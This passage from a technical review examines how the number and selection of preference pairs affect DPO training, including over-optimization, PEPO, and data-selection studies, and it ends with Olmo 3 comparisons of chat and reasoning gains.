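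Across all three methods, win rates rose with KL divergence, reached a peak and then fell. The runs with the loosest KL constraint reached their highest win rates only 25% of the way through the epoch. Their win rates then declined as their KL divergence kept growing.

A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates. The learning rate apparently stayed constant after a warm-up of 150 updates, so the checkpoint at 180 updates is effectively the result of a complete run on 23,000 pairs. With those settings, training on the remaining 69,000 pairs made the model worse, even though it had not seen any of them before.

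With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 points, and two checkpoints of one run must differ by about 6 points for the difference to be clear. The main evidence is that the pattern repeats across methods, values of β and model sizes. The pattern also appeared in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on a different dataset.

The smallest model reached much higher KL divergence under the same constraint and began over-optimizing almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization, and IPO was less prone to it than DPO. Models with 7 billion or more parameters might therefore tolerate longer training than these results suggest, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test them.

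They also fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants to estimate, it is

score = d · (a − b log d)

which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data support a rise followed by a fall more firmly than they support this particular equation.

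### Checkpoints that collapse to zero

Two years later, much stronger models could still fail within one epoch. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied losses that compare groups of answers to one prompt, usually eight good and eight bad. One of the starting models was the 7-billion-parameter SFT model from *Olmo 3*. A reward model sorted answers from 16 language models into the two groups, and each run made one pass over about 146,000 prompts in 1,139 updates.

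For most runs, the paper reports the last checkpoint and the one with the best mathematics scores, measured every 100 updates. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 32.0. All runs used the lowest β that the team tried.

| Loss | Best checkpoint | Score there | Final score | Final score with a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair per prompt | Update 1,100 | 43.8 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
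| All-Pairs: DPO loss averaged over 64 pairs per prompt | Update 300 | 42.6 | 3.1 | 52.2 |
| Softmax: each good answer against all the bad ones | Update 300 | 42.9 | 2.1 | 51.5 |
| MPO: all good answers against the whole group | Update 300 | 41.4 | 0.1 | 51.6 |
| Margin: average good answer against average bad one | Update 200 | 38.2 | 0.0 | 46.5 |

Without the likelihood term, all four group losses raised the mathematics score by 6 to 11 points in the first few hundred updates and then destroyed the model. At the end of the Margin run, the model also scored zero on every reasoning and coding test. It still scored 19.0 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where a meaningless answer may meet some of the requirements.

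The likelihood term adds the average negative log probability per token of the chosen answers to the loss. If a chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log probability of −115, the term is 1.15. If training lowers the log probability to −125, the term rises to 1.25. The DPO loss alone does not change if the log probability of the rejected answer falls by the same amount. The added term therefore penalizes widening the margin by making both answers less likely. In the runs by Leng and colleagues, the implicit reward of the chosen answers dropped sharply without the term but largely held up with it.

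With ordinary DPO, the Olmo model lost only a point after its best checkpoint. But one epoch of ordinary DPO lowered the mathematics score of a recent 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from 19.5 to 10.8. The same run with the likelihood term added finished at 21.5.

Even with the likelihood term, the score for the Margin loss fell from 50.6 at update 500 to 46.5 at the end. A higher β delayed the peak and reduced the drop. At the highest β, the score fell from 51.1 at update 1,100 to 49.6. On the Olmo and Gemma models, Leng and colleagues tested the losses without the likelihood term only at the lowest β, so a higher β might also have prevented some of the collapses.

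### A method with a guarantee

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, take a different approach and distrust any answer whose quality the data leave uncertain. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into a few separate subsets and trains a small set of added parameters on each, using a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. To generate text, it gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns to it, apart from a correction term, and rescales the results to sum to one.

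Suppose two such policies give one answer probabilities of 40% and 2%, and another answer 20% and 18%. Averaging would favour the first answer, at 21% against 19%. PEPO uses the lower values, 2% and 18%, which makes the second answer nine times as likely as the first. An answer that looks good only because of a few odd labels in one subset therefore loses most of its probability.

The guarantee concerns how well the data cover the answers that matter. For one prompt and a policy that always gives the same answer, the coverage coefficient is 1 divided by that answer's share of the data. In one of the paper's simulations, the best of three answers made up 93% of the data and the rarest 3%. The coefficient is 1.08 for the best answer and 33 for the rarest. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst such coefficient over all policies, because DPO may wrongly favour a rare answer that it has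 overrated. PEPO's depends only on the coefficient C of the policy it is compared with, and its shortfall against that policy is at most of the order of

√( C · e^R · X · A² / N )

where N is the pair count, R the largest possible reward, X the number of prompts and A the number of possible answers. (The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.) Under this bound, more pairs always help, and four times as many halve the possible shortfall.

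The theorem covers only a setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, where nothing learned about one prompt carries over to another. With just 1,000 possible answers, A² is a million, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for a real language model. The theorem shows that over-optimization is avoidable in principle, but evidence for using PEPO has to come from experiments.

Barla and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for several epochs. With DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model rose during the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. With PEPO, the win rate rose and stayed up when the method used two subsets for the 7B models and three for Llama. At its best epoch, PEPO reached 76.1% on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, compared with 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with an added SFT loss. That added loss is much like the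 likelihood term in *GroupDPO*.

Part of PEPO's stability may come from less training. With three subsets, each policy gets a third as many updates per epoch as DPO does, so after six epochs it has had as many updates as DPO has after two. A comparison at equal numbers of updates would be fairer. Using more subsets also left fewer pairs for each policy, which lowered the win rate on two of the models. PEPO also produces several policies that have to run together, so it can't easily serve as an intermediate stage before further training.

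The same experiments show that over-optimization is hard to notice during training. Stopping DPO when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest missed checkpoints that had better win rates despite their higher loss. To stop at the right moment, a team has to generate answers during training and judge them.

### Uninformative pairs and harmful steps

A large dataset can disappoint for two reasons that are easy to confuse: the extra pairs may contain no new information, or the extra training steps may do harm. These can occur together, because training on a pair with nothing new to teach still changes the model. If the only problem is a lack of new information, performance levels off. It declines only if the extra steps do harm or the pairs teach the wrong thing. The Resist pairs in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* taught the wrong thing, because they trained the model to reject sound arguments along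 with misleading ones.

Most dataset-size experiments can't separate the explanations, because pairs and steps increase together. A small set of runs could do it:

| Preference pairs | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 128 | 156 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 128 | 625 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 128 | 625 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 512 | 156 |

One epoch and four epochs on the same 20,000 pairs differ only in the amount of training, so if the longer run is worse, the extra steps do harm. Four epochs on 20,000 pairs and one epoch on 80,000 take the same number of steps, so any advantage of the larger set comes from new information. The run with batches of 512 is a second check because it uses all 80,000 pairs without repeating any or adding updates. Each run would need several seeds and ideally its own learning rate.

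Gao and colleagues made the key comparison for reward models, between training on new pairs and making repeated passes over the same ones. New pairs helped, while repeated passes made no difference. A search found no DPO study that varied the number of pairs and the number of steps separately, but several nearly isolate the effect of one or the other.

The evidence suggests that training for more steps on the same pairs harms the model. The DPO runs by Barla and colleagues peaked and then declined on an unchanged set of pairs. In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, the score fell by nearly four points when training went from one epoch to three, but most of that loss disappeared at a lower learning rate. The harm from extra steps therefore depends on how far each step moves the model.

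For pairs at fixed steps, Leng and colleagues provide an unusual test. Their All-Pairs loss made the same 1,139 updates on the same prompts, however many answers each prompt had. With the likelihood term and the lowest β, the final average over 15 benchmarks was:

| Answers per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 50.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 51.7 |
| 16 | 64 | 52.0 |

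When the number of updates stayed the same, more pairs improved the model, with clearly diminishing returns. The last row amounts to 9.3 million pairs, but they overlap heavily. Splitting 16 answers into eight good and eight bad gives at most 13.7 bits of information per prompt, compared with 1 bit for a single pair. DPO on one pair per prompt, the best and worst answers, achieved about half of the total gain and finished at 50.2.

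Without the likelihood term, the same change from one pair per prompt to 64 lowered the mathematics score from 42.8 to 3.1. Extra pairs can therefore seriously damage the model even when the number of steps is fixed. One possible reason is that averaging over 64 pairs makes each update less random, so successive updates point more consistently in the same direction and the policy drifts faster. If so, the number of steps is only a rough measure of how far the policy has moved, and KL divergence would be a better one.

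*POET* (2025) used DPO to train language models that rewrite prompts for image generators, in rounds of 10,000 pairs from a set of about 60,000. Results improved for six rounds, which used each pair about once. After that, image quality, aesthetics and the average win rate declined, although the images continued to match their prompts more closely. The timing suggests that repeating pairs caused the decline, but drift accumulated over the first six rounds could also explain it. *POET* did not test whether 10,000 new pairs in the seventh round would have continued the improvement.

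Studies with other aims could help by fixing the amount of training. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which compares pairs written by different models, uses 1,000 updates in batches of 128 for every run, so differences between its runs can't come from run length. When Huang and colleagues went from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs, the number of steps also increased, and the model got neither better nor worse. Extra steps are evidently not always harmful, at least over that range.

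The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests why the usual recipe becomes risky as datasets grow. They recommend a KL budget that grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. From 5,000 pairs to 500,000, that logarithm rises by 54%, while the number of updates grows a hundredfold. KL divergence doesn't grow in proportion to updates, and the theory was not tested on DPO. Still, if a team keeps its old learning rate and β for a much larger dataset, the policy can easily drift further from the reference model than the added information justifies.

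## Small selected sets that match the full set

If some preference pairs do more harm than good, leaving them out should improve the model. In an early test, *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reported an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.60% with 42,000 filtered pairs, against 9.60% with the unfiltered 63,000. At win rates this low, a clear difference takes about 2.1 points, so the 2-point gap is only weak evidence of a benefit. Later studies kept a much smaller share of the data, some a tenth or less, and report that the selected pairs can train a better model than the full set.

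A selected subset can outperform the full set because the full-set run had poor settings or because the selection used information from the whole pool, so a better result doesn't by itself show that most pairs are unnecessary.

### Four selection rules

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs with the clearest preference. Its method, BeeS, scores every pair with both an external reward model and the implicit reward of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. A pair ranks highly only if the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one on both.

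Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use an existing DPO model to measure the gap in implicit reward between the two answers in each pair. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, on the theory that a model learns the most from close comparisons.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the easy pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. (This is a different Gao from the one who ran the reward-model experiments.) They train models on random halves of the data, measure each pair's loss under models that were not trained on it, and keep the half of the pairs with the lowest loss.

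Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, score preference pairs in two ways and keep only those in the middle range on both. The first score is the implicit reward margin. The second is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on a separate validation set.

| Study and dataset | Starting model | Share kept | Full set | Random subset | Selected subset |
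|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 10% | 17.3 | 12.3 | 19.5 |
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10% | 28.6 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| Qi and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 10% | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Qi and colleagues, Skywork | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 10% | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Gao and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B after SFT | 50% | 15.1 | not tested | 27.1 |
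| Gao and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 50% | 18.2 | not tested | 24.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 87.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Qwen3-8B after SFT | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 71.5 |

The first six rows give length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The last two give win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts against the model's own SFT version, so the percentages are much higher.

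Some of these gains are too small to distinguish from noise. At win rates near 20%, two models have to differ by about 2.8 points for the difference to be clear, and the selected subset doesn't lead the full set by that much in either of the Qi rows or either of the Deng rows. In raw win rate, BeeS did lead by almost 4 points in both Deng rows, but longer answers may account for part of that lead. The gains reported by Gao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are well beyond the noise.

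In the most extreme case, also from BeeS, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, 2 to 3% of the total. GPT-4 judged the answers to 400 test prompts for summaries and dialogues, and to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts for UltraFeedback, this time against an older and weaker baseline.

| Training pairs | Forum summaries (92,858 pairs) | Dialogues (86,372 pairs) | UltraFeedback (61,135 pairs) |
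|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| 2,000 at random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| 2,000 with the most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |

On dialogues, the full set did slightly better than BeeS, but the difference was within the noise. On the other two datasets, 2,000 selected pairs did much better than the full set.

### How well random subsets do

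Comparing a selected subset with a random one shows how much of a result comes from selection and how much from the number of pairs. Qi and colleagues provide the best evidence that a random tenth can work about as well as the full set. They used four datasets with between 61,000 and 385,000 pairs, and a starting model with a length-controlled win rate of 2.6%. On average, DPO raised that rate to 18.3% with the full sets, 18.1% with random tenths and 19.2% with selected tenths, so the random tenths produced about 99% of the full sets' gain. In raw win rate, the random tenths beat the full set on three of the four datasets.

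In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, random subsets with 52 to 64% of the pairs did as well as the full set. Both had a win rate of 69.8% on AlpacaEval prompts, averaged over five models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Selected subsets of the same size reached 79.2%. The random and selected runs had the same number of pairs and updates, so the 9.4-point difference must come from which pairs they used.

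These results fit the square-root-log law, under which cutting 61,000 pairs to 6,100 should preserve about 89% of the gain, and keeping 64% of 48,900 pairs should preserve 98%. In both cases the expected loss is too small for a single AlpacaEval comparison to detect. When a random subset does nearly as well as the full set, it therefore shows that the curve is flat in this range. The omitted pairs may still be useful, since any other tenth of the data would probably have done about as well.

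For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues' selected subset raised the win rate against the SFT model from 28 to 37 percentage points above an even split, a 31% increase in the lead. If one treats that lead as the gain in the law, the same increase would take about 100 million pairs of ordinary quality. Win rates are not rewards, so this figure is only an illustration, but no realistic increase in the number of pairs would have had the same effect.

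In Deng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 experiments, a random tenth of UltraFeedback gave only 35% of the full set's gain with the SFT version of Llama-3-8B, and none with the Instruct version. These results are much lower than Qi and colleagues' results, and the difference is too large for the law to explain. A more likely reason is that the runs were too short. Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and two epochs for every set, so a tenth of the pairs also meant a tenth of the updates.

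If so, BeeS may outperform random selection partly because the model learns its pairs faster. Pairs with large margins are easy to learn, and the training loss fell faster on the BeeS subset than on any other. In a short run at a low learning rate, such pairs can change the model more. A longer run on the random subset might have narrowed the gap.

### Full-set runs with poor settings

On forum summaries, training on 2,000 random pairs scored almost 10 points higher than training on all 92,858. Selection can't explain this, because the pairs were random. The full-set run had 46 times as many updates at the same learning rate, which suggests that the extra steps hurt the results, as they have in other DPO experiments. The full set was therefore a weak baseline on this dataset, although BeeS also beat the random subset by 37 points.

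A comparison with *SimPO* suggests that the baseline was weak on chat as well. Deng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback from *SimPO* that contains the model's own answers. Training on the full set raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 32.3%, a gain of 9.4 points. Training on the 10% chosen by BeeS raised it to 36.4%, a gain of 13.4 points. But in *SimPO*, ordinary DPO gained 14.3 points on Llama 3 Instruct. With better settings, the full set might have matched the selected 10%.

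The benefit of BeeS also varied widely between models. With the same recipe for each model, it improved on the full set by 8.0 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 6.5 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. For Mistral, training on the full set had gained less than a point over the starting model. Deng and colleagues did not repeat any run, reasoning that such experiments are costly and relatively robust.

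Gao and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They tried five learning rates for DPO on the full set, then used the best one for the subset without retuning. They repeated each run with three seeds and used a reward model as judge. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the harder half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4 points overall. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order.

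Gao and colleagues' results on the standard benchmarks, in the table above, are less well controlled. They took the full-set scores from *SimPO* but searched over five learning rates for the selected subset. Raw win rates rose even more than length-controlled ones, from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral, and they acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

Training on a small subset can still lead to over-optimization. When Deng and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 and trained for two epochs on 6,000 pairs with large margins, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their AlpacaEval win rates fell by more than 10 points. For Mistral, the log probability of the chosen answers dropped from −400 to −1,400. Stopping after one epoch or reducing the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ avoided the problem. Yet when the pairs came from the model's own answers, training with the same low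 β on 3,000 BeeS pairs matched the results of training on a full set 20 times as large.

### The cost of finding the right pairs

All four methods select from the full set, so someone still has to collect the prompts, generate the answers and label them, and then a model has to score the pairs.

Qi and colleagues timed the process on Skywork, a set of 77,000 pairs. Scoring, selection and DPO on the chosen tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full set. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, DPO on the tenth took about 13 minutes, so scoring and selection took about 70. Cutting the training set by 90% saved only 34% of the time, and the 83 minutes exclude the time spent training the DPO model that did the scoring.

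The approach of Gao and colleagues takes more computation than ordinary DPO because they train six additional models, each on half the data, which amounts to three full epochs before the final run. Zhang and colleagues train for one epoch on the full training set and also train a model on the validation set before they select pairs and start again.

The comparison also favors the selected subset because its result draws on more labeled pairs. UltraFeedback is split into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs, and the full-set run uses only the training pairs. The selected run trains on about 31,300 pairs, but the validation pairs help to choose them. The labels of about 43,500 pairs therefore influence its result directly, and the selection model has trained on the rest too. A full-set run on all 61,135 pairs would have been a useful additional baseline.

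Selecting pairs saves little computation when a model generates its own training data. In an iterative version of DPO, Deng and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 20,000 prompts in every round, then used BeeS to keep 5,000 of the resulting pairs. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% without selection. They still had to generate and score 100,000 answers per round, which took about three and a half hours.

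The effort of selecting pairs would matter less if one selection worked for many models, but the evidence on this is mixed. Qi and colleagues selected Skywork pairs with three different model families and trained a reward model on each selection. The scores ranged only from 74.9% to 75.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs selected vary with the model, with more overlap within a model family than between families. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the result was slightly worse than with the larger model's own ranking. A ready-made subset may be a good starting point, but it probably won't be the best subset for every model.

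### Results on mathematics and other fixed-answer tests

Nearly all the gains above come from judged chat. Gao and colleagues also ran tests with fixed answers, and on GSM8K the easiest half of UltraFeedback did worse than the full set for all four models:

| Starting model after SFT | Before DPO | Full set | Easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
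| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |

The Gemma difference is within the noise, and the Qwen difference is barely outside it. For Mistral, the same selection raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points but lowered the mathematics score by 16. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. Mathematics problems are often among the difficult pairs that their method removes, and the Mistral model often wrote a correct solution in a conversational style, without the answer format that the test requires. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its mathematics score to 28.6%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from an extra tenth of the dataset, so much of the loss probably came from format.

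Qi and colleagues tested reasoning only with reward models. On Skywork, a reward model trained on the full set ranked 83.5% of reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 61.4% for one trained on their selected tenth and 63.4% for one trained on a random tenth. On RLHFlow, a set of 100,000 pairs, the corresponding scores were 77.2%, 69.9% and 75.6%. The selected subset did worse than the random one on both datasets, though the two were about equal on UltraFeedback. Reward models and DPO policies can respond differently to the same data, but these results give no reason to expect a subset chosen for chat to preserve reasoning.

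*When Data is the Algorithm* presents UltraMix, the main example of a smaller set that improves fixed-answer scores. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the *Tülu 3* set. The researchers combined five public datasets, removed duplicates and kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen answer that a reward model scored highly and above the rejected one. They then relaxed some of these criteria to restore pairs for mathematics, code and general instructions.

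With identical training settings, all eight models tested scored higher with UltraMix than with the *Tülu 3* set, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on an average of 14 benchmarks. The Llama-3.1-8B average rose from 54.0 to 56.0. GSM8K scores rose from 79.5% to 82.5% on that model and from 76.8% to 82.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

However, adding pairs to the intermediate versions of UltraMix still helped. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat the *Tülu 3* set on six of the eight models, but on Llama its average was only 0.2 points higher and its scores for code and instruction following were lower. Adding 17,000 pairs for mathematics and code raised the average on every model, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Another 3,000 pairs, mostly ordinary questions and reasoning tasks with slightly weaker prompts, added 0.2 to 0.7 points, so strict filtering had evidently removed some useful pairs.

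UltraMix also draws on four datasets besides *Tülu 3*, so it is not a subset of the *Tülu 3* set. Its advantage could come partly from greater variety, and the main comparisons include no random sample of 190,000 pairs from the same pool. The result shows that a better mix can outperform a larger one, but it does not show that 30% of the *Tülu 3* pairs were useless.

### Wrong labels, weak contrast and pairs that are too hard

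Wrong labels are the simplest explanation for harmful pairs. In four of the five datasets that *When Data is the Algorithm* examined, an independent reward model agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be reward model errors or pairs whose two answers are about equally good. But DPO can give mislabelled pairs large weights, so even a modest share of them could do harm.

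Deng and colleagues' results on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins support this explanation. A model trained on a random sample of the dataset preferred the rejected answer in these pairs. Training on 2,000 of them gave a win rate of 37.0% on UltraFeedback, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. The training loss fell as quickly as it did on good pairs, so the model learned the reversed preferences without difficulty.

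Gao and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main problem. They took a set of 7,000 pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40%, and still saw the same decline in performance. This test is crude, because if 30% of those hard pairs had wrong labels, swapping all of them would leave 70% wrong. The result therefore rules out only that most of the hard labels were reversed. Their second test, which used a reward model to correct individual labels in UltraFeedback, is more convincing. The length-controlled win rate rose by less than one percentage point, from 15.1% to 15.4% on Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% on Llama.

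They suggest instead that some pairs are too hard for the model. In experiments with Qwen-2.5 models on the 7,000-pair set, training on the easiest 64% of the pairs worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, and training on the easiest 81% worked best for one with 14 billion. Each percentage is an estimate, taken from the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs. One would expect the larger model to benefit from more of the hard pairs if larger models can learn finer distinctions, but larger models may also be less sensitive to wrong labels. The ranking cannot separate these explanations, because a pair has a high loss on a model that hasn't seen it both when the label is wrong and when the difference is too subtle for the model to recognize.

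Changing the learning rate did not prevent or delay the decline on the hard pairs, which suggests that poor settings were not the only cause. Extra steps alone can't explain the results of Zhang and colleagues either, since selected subsets did much better than random subsets trained for the same number of updates. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the pairs their method had discarded, the model still beat its SFT version on 61% of AlpacaEval prompts, so these pairs were of some use by themselves. But adding them to the selected pairs lowered the win rate from 87.1% to 78.4%.

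Pairs with little contrast may contribute little to training. If the two answers are almost equally good, the label is nearly random, and the policy may learn an accidental difference such as a turn of phrase. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with margins near zero gave win rates of 73.3% or 77.1%, depending on the reward used to measure the margin, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. *Olmo 3* also found that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters, with benchmark averages ranging from 55.4 to 60.4 across preference sets that differed in contrast.

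The success of Qi and colleagues' method is hard to reconcile with this. They argue that pairs with a small gap produce larger gradients. That is true for the model that measures the gap, but the policy they then train gives all pairs the same weight at first. Their rule also keeps pairs with negative gaps, the kind that ruined the model in Deng and colleagues' test on the same dataset.

One possible explanation is that the two implicit rewards measure different things. Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on pairs from the dataset itself, so a strongly negative margin means a pair contradicts the dataset's usual preferences. Qi and colleagues used a finished DPO model from another project, whose disagreements with UltraFeedback may have more to do with taste or answer length. Even so, their rule of choosing pairs with the smallest gaps seems to become risky when very few pairs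 are kept. The reward models they trained on the 5% of a human-labelled set with the smallest gaps reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%.

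## How the best number of pairs differs between chat and reasoning

Developers usually run DPO on one set of preference pairs to improve several skills at once, including conversation, mathematics and code, and a number of pairs that suits one skill may be too small or too large for another. The clearest measurements come from *Olmo 3*, which describes two kinds of model from the Allen Institute for AI: Think models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

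### Three tests on the same kind of pairs

The team ran its size experiment while developing the Instruct models, using what it calls delta-learning pairs. Each consists of a prompt, an answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and an answer from a small one (Qwen3 0.6B). The large model's answer is always the chosen one, so no judge has to compare them. The idea is that a model learns from a pair mainly through the difference in quality between the two answers. The team had seen an example of this with the Think models. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made them worse, but the same reasoning was useful when paired with much weaker answers.

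As the number of delta-learning pairs grew, three tests behaved as follows:

| Test | Task | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions, scored by a language model | Rises up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalls or falls |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles with one correct solution | Rises up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalls or falls |
| AIME 2024 | 30 competition mathematics problems | Still rising where the other two begin to drop |

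This contrast is between one mathematics test and two other tests that have little in common. It is not a contrast between chat and reasoning, because ZebraLogic is also a reasoning test. Its puzzles have a single right answer, and the score does not depend on a judge's preferences.

A model's ZebraLogic score could fall even if its reasoning hasn't worsened, because the test requires the solution in a structured data format. A model that has drifted far from its starting point might solve a puzzle but get the format wrong. AIME, by contrast, requires only a final number. Counting the answers that the scoring program couldn't read would help distinguish formatting errors from reasoning errors.

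The AIME curve is also based on very few problems. The team averages 32 answers to each, so repeated evaluations of one model have a standard deviation of only 0.54 points, about the same as for ZebraLogic and less than half of AlpacaEval's. But each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a handful could produce a steady rise. Still, initial experiments with pairs judged by a GPT model showed similar trends, which suggests the pattern isn't specific to delta-learning pairs.

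The team responded by tuning the number of pairs along with the learning rate, after first looking for the best mix of prompts with 100,000 pairs as its baseline. It chose among the resulting models by their benchmark scores and by reading their answers. The released preference sets contain 200,000 prompts for the Think models and 259,922 for the Instruct models. The final runs used one epoch and batches of 128:

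| Model | Pairs | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 150,000 | 1,172 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Think 32B | 200,000 | 1,563 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 2,031 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

All three runs used many more pairs than the number at which AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores stopped improving. One likely reason is that the team judged models on a broad set of tests, where continued gains in mathematics can outweigh small losses elsewhere. The final Instruct set also mixed delta-learning pairs with GPT-judged pairs and multi-turn conversations, so its best size could differ from that of a set with only delta-learning pairs.

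The learning rates differ far more than the pair counts. Multiplying the number of updates by the peak learning rate gives a crude measure of how much training a model received. By this measure, the 7B Instruct model got about 22 times as much as the 7B Think model, although it had less than twice as many pairs. The table suggests that the Think models needed much gentler training, but it doesn't show that long reasoning needs slightly fewer pairs than direct answers.

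### Scores before and after DPO

The final runs don't form a scaling curve, since each model has only one published size, but they do show how unevenly the gains from DPO fall. Each entry gives the score after SFT and then the score after DPO:

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 12.7 → 35.2 |
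| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 → 60.6 | 70.5 → 74.5 | 18.0 → 28.4 | 30.6 → 51.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 → 28.3 | 37.0 → 34.4 | 27.4 → 29.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 |

These AlpacaEval scores use GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so they are not comparable with those from other papers.

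DPO greatly improved the Instruct models in both chat and mathematics. It helped the Think models much less on AIME. The 7B Think model gained 5 points there but lost 2 on MATH, which has easier problems. Precise instruction-following got slightly worse in both Think models but improved in both Instruct models.

Part of the Instruct model's gain in mathematics may be recovered ability. The 7B Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT version, which scored 69.6 on AIME 2024. SFT on direct answers lowered the score to 6.7, and DPO raised it to 23.5. If the model already had much of the ability, the pairs may mostly have taught it to use that ability in its ordinary answers. Teaching a model mathematics it has never learned could take a very different number of pairs.

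The kind of pair also affected mathematics more than chat. On a development version of the 7B model, *Olmo 3* compared several preference sets:

| Preference pairs | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-judged, with deliberately weak rejected answers | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| Delta-learning | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds | 80.0 | 49.8 |

Delta-learning pairs raised the MATH score almost twice as much as GPT-judged pairs did, a difference of 6 points, while the AlpacaEval results were too close to distinguish. A team that tried only GPT-judged pairs might therefore have underestimated how much further DPO could improve mathematics performance.

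### SmolLM3 with and without extended thinking

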